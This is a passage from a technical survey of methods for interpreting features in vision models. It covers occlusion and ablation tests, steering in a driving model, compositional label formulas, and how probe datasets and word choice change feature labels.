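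A comparison with masks would completely miss this. Take an image of 256 patches in which a dog covers 40, and suppose that an Elsewhere feature fires on 200 of the background patches and on 2 at the edge of the dog. These numbers are invented, as Fel and colleagues do not report IoU. The result is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{2}{202 + 40 - 2} = 0.008$$

although the feature would not fire at all without the dog. A feature that fired on 202 random patches would score about 0.15, so 0.008 is far below chance. That is a useful warning sign, but a grass feature could also score this low. Against a mask for everything except the dog, both would do well. Only removing the dog distinguishes them.

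The attention example shows one way such a feature could arise. Suppose the dog patches receive the same 2.4 from attention as the grass, but their own content contributes −5. The sum is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero, while the grass still gets 2.5. It is unknown whether DINOv2 works like this. Fel and colleagues mention another interpretation, in which the model spreads evidence about the object over the rest of the image.

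Their DINOv2 model had four registers, so registers do not prevent this kind of displacement. The evidence is mainly example maps, so it is hard to tell how common these features are. Benchmarks can also exclude these features by design. Gu and colleagues, for example, leave out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background before testing explanations.

### Hiding the firing region, the object and a control region

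Researchers can test a feature by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the feature's activation changes. This requires photographs in which the feature fires and the labelled object has a mask.

1. Record the feature's activation on every patch of its firing region $S$.
2. Hide the firing region and run the model again.
3. Restore it, hide the labelled object instead, and run the model again.
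4. Do the same with a random region of equal size that overlaps neither.
5. Compare the three drops.

The drop after hiding region $R$ is

$$D_R = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i^{(R)}}{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the original activation on patch $i$ and $a_i^{(R)}$ the activation with $R$ hidden. Both sums run over the original firing region, wherever the hidden region is. The next table shows invented averages over 100 photographs. The dog and the firing region cover 40 patches each.

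| The feature responds to | It fires on | Drop, firing region hidden | Drop, dog hidden | Drop, random region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | the dog | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| grass | grass beside the dog | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| the dog | grass beside the dog | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| a dog on grass | grass beside the dog | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

The last three features fire in the same region, which doesn't overlap the dog (IoU of zero). Hiding the dog distinguishes the grass feature from the other two, and hiding the grass distinguishes those two from each other.

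We should compute the differences for each photograph before averaging. For the displaced dog feature, hiding the dog lowers the activation by 0.79 more than hiding the control region. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.30 across the 100 photographs, its standard error is 0.03, so the result is clear. If the dog and the firing region have different sizes, each needs its own control. A good control has the same shape as the region it is compared with and is about as close to the patches in $S$.

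If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough to activate the feature, researchers should hide both or show each dog alone on a blank background.

### Grey boxes, blur and inpainting

Hesse and colleagues trained their networks on images of incomplete birds, but an already trained model such as DINOv2 has not been adapted to images with hidden parts. Covering a region with a grey box adds sharp edges, and the feature's activation can drop because the image is unusual. If the grey area has the shape of a dog, the dog's outline is still visible and can keep the activation high.

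Altering a random region controls for the general effect of damaging the image, provided the comparison is fair. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) blurs regions instead of filling them with a flat colour, because blur removes detail while creating fewer sharp artefacts. The study tests eight SAE features of an aircraft classifier, for parts such as landing gear and cabin windows. For each of a feature's top 50 patches, it blurs either that patch, the surrounding three-by-three block, or a random patch or block in the same image, then records the feature's activation and the classifier's output.

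However, a random patch may show only sky, and blurring sky removes very little. Blurring another part of the aircraft with a similar amount of detail would be a stricter control. Blur also works badly for features that respond to colour or large shapes, because it leaves both visible.

Inpainting fills the hidden region with plausible content from an image generator, such as more grass where the dog was. The result looks much more natural than a grey box, but the generator can change too much or too little. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) shows some failures of a generator that edits whole street scenes from written instructions. In one, the generator added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

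Copying only the inpainted region back into the original photograph keeps the rest of the image unchanged. Researchers should also inpaint the control region and check that the generator has not replaced the dog with a cat or drawn another dog at the end of the leash. If grey boxes, blur and inpainting all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on the flaws of any one method. Paired rendered scenes avoid most of these flaws, but their content is less natural.

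### Whether the model uses the feature

Hiding the dog changes many features at once, so it cannot show whether the model uses this one. The simplest way to test this is ablation, which sets the feature to zero and leaves the image unchanged. Bau and colleagues used it in 2020 to study what individual units contribute to a network's output. Gu and colleagues, who cite that work, add that a changed prediction alone does not identify the property the feature encodes. For example, the "dog" score could fall after ablation whether the feature encodes dogs or fur.

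With SAE latents, the reconstruction can also change the output. Sharma therefore encodes the activations, sets one latent to zero, decodes the result, and compares it with the unmodified reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues avoid the problem by using the subtraction formula, which leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Sharma also suppresses a random latent as a control, but this only works if that latent is active on the image, since setting a zero to zero changes nothing. The best control is a latent that fires in the same places with similar strength.

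The location of the ablation also matters. Sharma compares removing a latent at its single most active position with removing it at all 49 positions of the feature map. Ablating a displaced feature in the wrong place would be misleading. An Elsewhere feature for dogs is inactive on the dog, so removing it only within the dog mask would leave the output unchanged even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

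Fel and colleagues measure how much their classifier uses a latent without ablating it. The classifier is linear, so a latent's importance for a class is its average activation multiplied by how well its direction matches the class's weights. A feature that fires weakly over a large area can therefore rank near the top. If two features match the class's weights equally well, one with an activation of 1 on 200 background patches contributes as much as one with an activation of 5 on 40 dog patches.

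A small effect after ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because other latents may encode nearly the same information. Sharma concludes that the information behind the aircraft predictions is often spread over several regions and latents. In those cases, removing a whole group at once is more informative.

### Image edits and steering in a driving model

Gagvani and colleagues compared what activates a feature with what that feature does. They studied a model that plans a car's path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The model combines these inputs into one vector, and the team trained SAEs with 384 latents on it. Because there is only one vector per image, the latents have no activation maps, so the study provides no evidence about where in the image they fire.

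To test what activates a latent, the team edited the image and kept the other inputs fixed. The edits included changing 193 traffic lights from green to red and adding 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians. To test what a latent does, they increased its value, which is called steering, and measured how much braking increased in the planned path. If a latent represents "red light" and the planner uses it to stop, turning the light red should increase the latent's value, and increasing that value should increase braking.

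For the latents that responded most to these edits, the response to the edit and the steering effect had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so the response to an edit explains only about 3% of the variation in the steering effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relationship as consistently positive but moderate, and note that some visually responsive latents do not have a clear effect on braking. The results support the second point more strongly than the first, because a latent's response to red lights is a very weak predictor of how much it affects braking.

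Imperfect edits probably weaken the correlation. Steering is also a limited test of whether the model uses a latent, because it can push the latent to values it rarely reaches. Steering shows that the latent can change the path, while ablation shows whether the path depends on the latent's normal value. Some latents did have large, specific effects. Increasing latent 137 raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations, and braking increased in all 64 scenes tested.

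When the team varied the three inputs separately, the route explained 26.1% of the variation in the latents, the car's recent motion explained 24.0%, and the image alone explained 14.3%. Combinations of the image with the other two inputs explained another 18.5%. A latent that is active at red lights may therefore be responding mostly to the car having slowed down.

The team also checked whether correlations in unedited scenes predicted the effects of steering. For braking, latents that were more active when the planned path braked harder also tended to increase braking when steered, with a correlation of 0.434 across 270 latents. For path curvature, the correlation was −0.289, and the steering effect had the same sign as the correlation in unedited scenes for only 40% of latents. Steering a latent that was active on sharp turns, in order to make the car turn more sharply, would more often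 than not have made the path straighter.

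## Finding out what a feature encodes when no label fits

A feature that scores badly against every label may fire on things with nothing in common, or it may respond to something specific that the dataset has no label for. The scores cannot distinguish these cases, since a perfect detector for vertical rails can score as badly as noise if the dataset has no masks for rails.

Testing whether a feature is coherent doesn't require labels. A person or a model looks at some images on which the feature fires strongly and some on which it doesn't fire, then judges which of two new images activates it more. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so judging a single feature takes a fair number of pairs. With five pairs, about 31 of every 1,000 incoherent features would get a perfect score by luck. With 40 pairs, the probability of getting at least 28 right by luck is below 1%. A feature that passes is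 coherent, even if nobody can name it. Failing is weaker evidence, because the judge may have missed the pattern.

Annotators for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) described about 6,600 SAE features from all layers of three vision transformers. They found features that ordinary labels leave out, including features for curves at particular angles, features for particular rows or columns of the patch grid, and a feature for L-shaped corners that stops firing when the corner is split across several patches. Raters found middle-layer features harder to interpret than early or late ones. Some middle-layer features encode things like the space between two objects or a vanishing point, which take effort to recognise, and a hurried reviewer could easily dismiss these features as incoherent.

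### How a vocabulary can miss a feature

| Problem | Example | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels too coarse | The feature responds to white tails, but the only label is "bird" | High precision, low recall, and the same part or kind of thing each time | Add narrower labels and score them on new images |
| Labels too fine | The feature responds to animals, but the labels are "dog", "cat" and "horse" | High recall for several related labels, low precision for each | Merge the masks under a broader term and score again |
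| Several labels at once | Dogs and cars | High recall for unrelated labels whose precisions add up to nearly 1 | Score "dog or car" on new images |
| A property in the same place as an object | How dense the spots on a wing are | Another feature has almost the same map, or activation varies a lot between objects with the same label | Change the property and keep the object |
| A position or relation | The top row, or the gap between two objects | The average map over many images has a fixed pattern, or the feature fires between labelled objects | Move the objects, one at a time |
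| A pattern without a name | Vertical rails | The top patches look alike but have different labels | Write the missing label, outline it on new images and score it |

These signs are only hints. High precision with low recall can mean that the label is too coarse, but a strict threshold also produces this pattern, so it should persist at looser thresholds if the label is the cause. A feature that fires next to an object may be responding to the object itself, with its activation displaced. Hiding the object would show whether it is.

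### Combining labels with "and", "or" and "not"

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single labels to logical formulas. "Or" joins two masks, "and" keeps only the pixels they share, and "and not" removes one mask from another.

Suppose label A covers 60 patches and label B covers 40 others. A feature fires on 50 patches of A, 30 of B and nothing else.

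| Label | In both | In either | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| A or B | 80 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Network Dissection would label this feature an A detector and count the 30 patches of B as mistakes. The formula accounts for all of the feature's firing.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They keep the ten best formulas, extend each by one label in every possible way, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

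"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes channels with logical formulas that combine labels. One channel's formula, for example, is "(water or river) and not blue". The paper tests this on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, using the 1,105 ADE20K labels in Broden. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single labels and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten labels. Network Dissection labels one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-label formula for that channel adds pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

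Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 fired for at least some unrelated things. For 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were clearly related. Another 10 were narrower versions of an existing label, like the water channel. For the remaining 28, the images shared a visible pattern, but the words had no clear relation to each other. For example, a channel that detects vertical rails has the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape".

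For these 28 channels, the formula only hints at the concept, and a person has to look at the images to identify it. So some of the 40 "unrelated" channels may encode patterns that the inspectors didn't recognise. Mu and Andreas list noisy activations and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons for the behaviour their formulas don't explain.

### Why longer formulas score higher by chance

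Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best IoU, since the search can always keep a shorter one. It also takes surprisingly little to raise it. Suppose a formula has a certain IoU, and we use "or" to add a label that doesn't overlap with it. If $i$ of the new label's pixels are inside the firing region and $e$ are outside, the IoU rises whenever

$$\frac{i}{e} > \mathrm{IoU}$$

In the example above, B has 30 patches inside and 10 outside, and 30/10 far exceeds A's IoU of 0.56. But when the IoU is only 0.059, adding a label raises it if more than 5.6% of the label's pixels are in the firing region. For a channel that fires on 0.5% of all pixels, that is about eleven times the share expected by chance. A common label is unlikely to reach 5.6% by chance, but some rare labels probably will, because a single photograph can contain much of their area. Each of these adds very little to the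 IoU, but a ten-label formula can include several.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that the highest possible IoU would converge to 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long. Their expression for the number of candidate formulas gives about 15 billion with up to three labels from a vocabulary of 1,198, although many are equivalent. With 500 independent examples, the error bound from the section on matching features to labels is 0.10 for single labels and 0.16 for all these formulas. Both bounds are larger than most IoU scores in this literature.

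*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) shows that a higher IoU can come with lower detection accuracy, which is the same as recall. Formulas with up to three labels had a higher IoU than single labels for nearly all units, but the single label had higher recall for about half of them. Longer formulas generally had higher IoU and lower recall.

Untrained networks are a useful baseline. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and searches for a formula for each range. In untrained networks, every range got a default formula like "black or blue or grey", which covers much of any photograph. In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges got default formulas, and the lowest ranges had the highest mean IoU, at 0.27. The highest ranges had a mean IoU of 0.09,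 but none of their formulas were defaults. Comparing IoU between ranges would therefore favour the least informative formulas.

Searching for labels in separate activation ranges reveals behaviour that a single threshold misses. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By a subjective count in the study, only about 15% of neurons had related labels in every range.

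Even a formula with a good score can contain parts that the data never tested. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a unit for which beam search found "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". This formula suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such ball pits. Their algorithm, which always finds a formula with the highest possible IoU, returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which has the same score.

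For three networks, between 9% and 39% of the beam-search formulas differed from the optimal ones. The optimal formulas had only slightly higher IoU, for example 0.077 instead of 0.073 on average in the ResNet. Beam search therefore gets close to the best possible score, but the formulas are harder to trust, because quite different descriptions of a neuron can have almost the same score.

Held-out images and shuffled masks help with formulas as they do with single labels, as long as the search on shuffled masks allows formulas of the same length. Researchers can also remove each label from a formula in turn and keep only the labels that improve the score on the held-out images.

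### Adding the missing label

Formulas can only combine existing labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* lets researchers write their own list of labels and uses a segmentation model to make the masks. The list can have separate groups, such as objects, parts and colours, and the model assigns every pixel to the most likely label in each group. The search for formulas then works as before.

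One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K has no label for. The search returned the label for trade and brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added "shop" and "window shop" to the list of labels, both appeared in the formula and the IoU rose. The researchers argue that adding labels is safe because the search leaves out any that don't match the neuron.

A label written after looking at a feature's firing regions has been fitted to those images, so a fair test needs new images. Adding a label can also change the masks for existing labels. Each pixel gets only one label per group, so "window shop" can take pixels from "building" or "window", and the scores before and after the change use different masks.

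The choice between human and model masks also affects which labels a feature gets. On ADE20K, with the same list of labels, the two kinds of mask gave similar IoU scores, but in the highest activation range their formulas shared only 56% of their labels. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". The paper used WordNet, a database that links words to more general terms, to merge such labels, but WordNet has gaps and could not merge "cushion" and "pillow". Visual patterns are a harder problem, because current segmentation models are not built to outline them.

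### Features that fire on the same pixels

No mask can separate two properties that occupy the same pixels. Gu and colleagues developed Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), published in November 2026, for cases like their two features for a pattern's presence and its density. RecSAEI changes a feature's value inside the model and turns the result back into an image, so that a person can look at the difference. The steps for a patch feature are:

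1. Find the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activation on the image, with a minimum of four patches.
2. Multiply the feature's activation on those patches by a factor $\gamma$.
3. Run the rest of the vision model.
4. Reconstruct an image from the final patch vectors, using a decoder trained for this purpose.
5. Compare the images for small and large values of $\gamma$.

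If $f_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation on a patch and $\mathbf{w}_k$ its decoder direction, the new patch vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\gamma - 1)\, f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. Like the ablation formula used by Stevens and colleagues, this scaling leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

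One feature's top images show birds with pale tails. Increasing its value made the tail whiter in the reconstruction, which suggests that the feature encodes colour rather than pose or flight.

#### Predicting which image activates the feature more

To measure whether such reconstructions help, Gu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it to pick which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. For every combination of dataset and vision model, they tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

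| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and bottom images and reconstructions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom images (those with the feature's highest and lowest activations) raised DINOv3's accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on the three specialised datasets and lowered it slightly on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Adding bottom images to the top images helped much more, raising DINOv3's accuracy by about six points on the specialised datasets, and it requires no decoder. Bottom images are therefore the better first choice for researchers who can add only one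 kind of evidence.

Another experiment on 200 NABirds features compared this accuracy with IoU. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description from each kind of evidence, and the team scored how well the region matching the description overlapped the region where the feature fired.

| Evidence | IoU of the description | Accuracy from the description | Accuracy from the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.240 | 62.9% | 63.4% |
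| Top images and reconstructions | 0.234 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top and bottom images | 0.248 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Top and bottom images and reconstructions | 0.232 | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The IoU hardly changed, while accuracy from the same kind of description ranged from 62.9% to 67.3%. The descriptions based on all the evidence had the lowest IoU, although they were over four points more accurate than those based on top images alone. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the detection model, which cannot reliably locate fine details of birds.

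The last column suggests that some of what a feature encodes is hard to put into a sentence. With all the evidence, the model did 5.8 points better with the images than with its own description of them. But it may have done so partly by matching overall appearance, without working out which property the feature encodes.

#### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark excludes background features (including "elsewhere" features and those for habitat), features that are active very often, and features for which the team could not find five suitable pairs. The results therefore apply to features that fire mostly on the main object, and RecSAEI may work less well on others.

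To check the reconstructions for errors, the team fed each one back into the vision model and measured the feature again. For patch features, the activation had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. A visible change in the image may therefore come from the decoder and have little to do with the feature. Researchers can run the same check on every reconstruction and discard those that fail.

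The method was more reliable for class-token features, at 87.0%. For these, RecSAEI changes the patch features that contribute most. In one comparison, combining 256 patch features raised the class-token feature by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 after reconstruction. Changing the patches along the raw gradient instead raised it by 342.5 inside the model but lowered it by 18.5 after reconstruction.

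### How the probe dataset changes the label

A feature can also get a wrong label because of the photographs used to test it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they labelled with both, 60 got very different labels. The table shows five of their examples.

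| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | tv | 0.251 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv | 0.086 |

Neurons 318 and 435 have related labels across the two datasets, and a person could guess what they respond to, but the other three neurons have unrelated labels. All ten scores exceed Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, so a researcher with only one of the datasets could not have told from the scores that the other dataset would give some neurons an unrelated label.

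One possible explanation is that neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the maximum possible score is low for rare labels. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. If dogs filled 4% of each of those ADE20K images, they would cover 0.02% of all pixels, and a channel that fires on 0.5% of pixels could score at most 0.04 for "dog". Comparing recall on the two datasets would be a better check.

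Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences in frequency cause much of the disagreement, and they recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* shows what can happen when the probe images don't. When the researchers tested a bird classifier on ADE20K, "pool table" was among the best-matching labels, with an IoU of 0.328, although the bird photographs contain no pool tables. Participants in a user study rated the explanations' relevance to the bird task from 1 to 5. Explanations based on ADE20K averaged 1.51, compared with 4.30 for those based on bird photographs and a suitable list of labels.

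Probe images that resemble the training data also share its correlations, so it is better to use them to find candidate labels and then test those labels on images that break the correlations.

### When the expected word is the wrong one

Researchers can choose a word that doesn't work even when they know exactly what is in an image. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (February 2026) give an example in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They made synthetic images of simple shapes that differed in one property, such as hollow and filled ellipses, and trained versions of OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text, to classify them. They then tested thousands of common English words to find which concepts affected the model's answers.

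The image-and-text model CLIP scored how well each word matched every image. For each word, the team fitted a direction in OpenFlamingo's activations to these scores and measured how much OpenFlamingo's answer changed along that direction. The words that had a significant effect were "loops" and "spots" for the ellipses, and "bars" and "cube" for a set of rectangles. The team had expected "empty" and "filled" to matter for the ellipses, and "striped" and "solid" for the rectangles, but none of these had a significant effect.

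If the team had tried only the expected words, they would have concluded that the model ignored properties it was using. This example involves directions in a model's activations rather than masks or SAE features, but any method that relies on CLIP or a segmenter to interpret a word can lead to the same mistake. Trying several synonyms helps prevent it. The team found the replacement words by looking at the top results, so those words also need to be tested on new images.

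The method failed for position. Its scores for left versus right and top versus bottom had no significant positive correlation with the measured effect of moving the shape. For the other six pairs of properties, the correlation was above 0.6.

A misleading word can also get a high score. In photographs of skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura", a medical term for purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin, seemed to make the model more likely to call a lesion malignant. The images that matched these words best showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. To test whether the ink influenced the model, the team drew purple dots on images of healthy skin. In most settings, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant", and the team's analysis had predicted the one exception.

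### The case for starting with known labels

Although labels can fail in many ways, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* uses them to judge a method for discovering new concepts by how well it finds known ones. It calls ADE20K a "controlled testbed for rediscovery". The SAE is trained without the labels, so a match between a feature and a labelled category shows that the SAE can find that category on its own.

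The strongest reason for using known labels is that only they let researchers count what a method missed. They also protect against wishful interpretation, since a person looking at nine images can nearly always think of something they have in common. If an SAE has no usable feature for "wall" or "sky", there is little reason to trust its unnamed features.

A good score is little evidence about the features that no label fits. The study looked for one latent per class, so its 151 classes can match at most 151 of the SAE's 16,384 latents, or less than 1%. The rest could all be incoherent without lowering the score. ADE20K's labels are also mostly for things with clear outlines, so researchers who choose between SAEs by this score alone may favour one that finds furniture over one that finds curves, positions or textures.

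Matching features to known labels is a sensible first test of an SAE, but not every feature has to pass it. If a feature matches no known label, the next step is to check whether someone who has seen examples of where it fires can predict where it will fire on new images.
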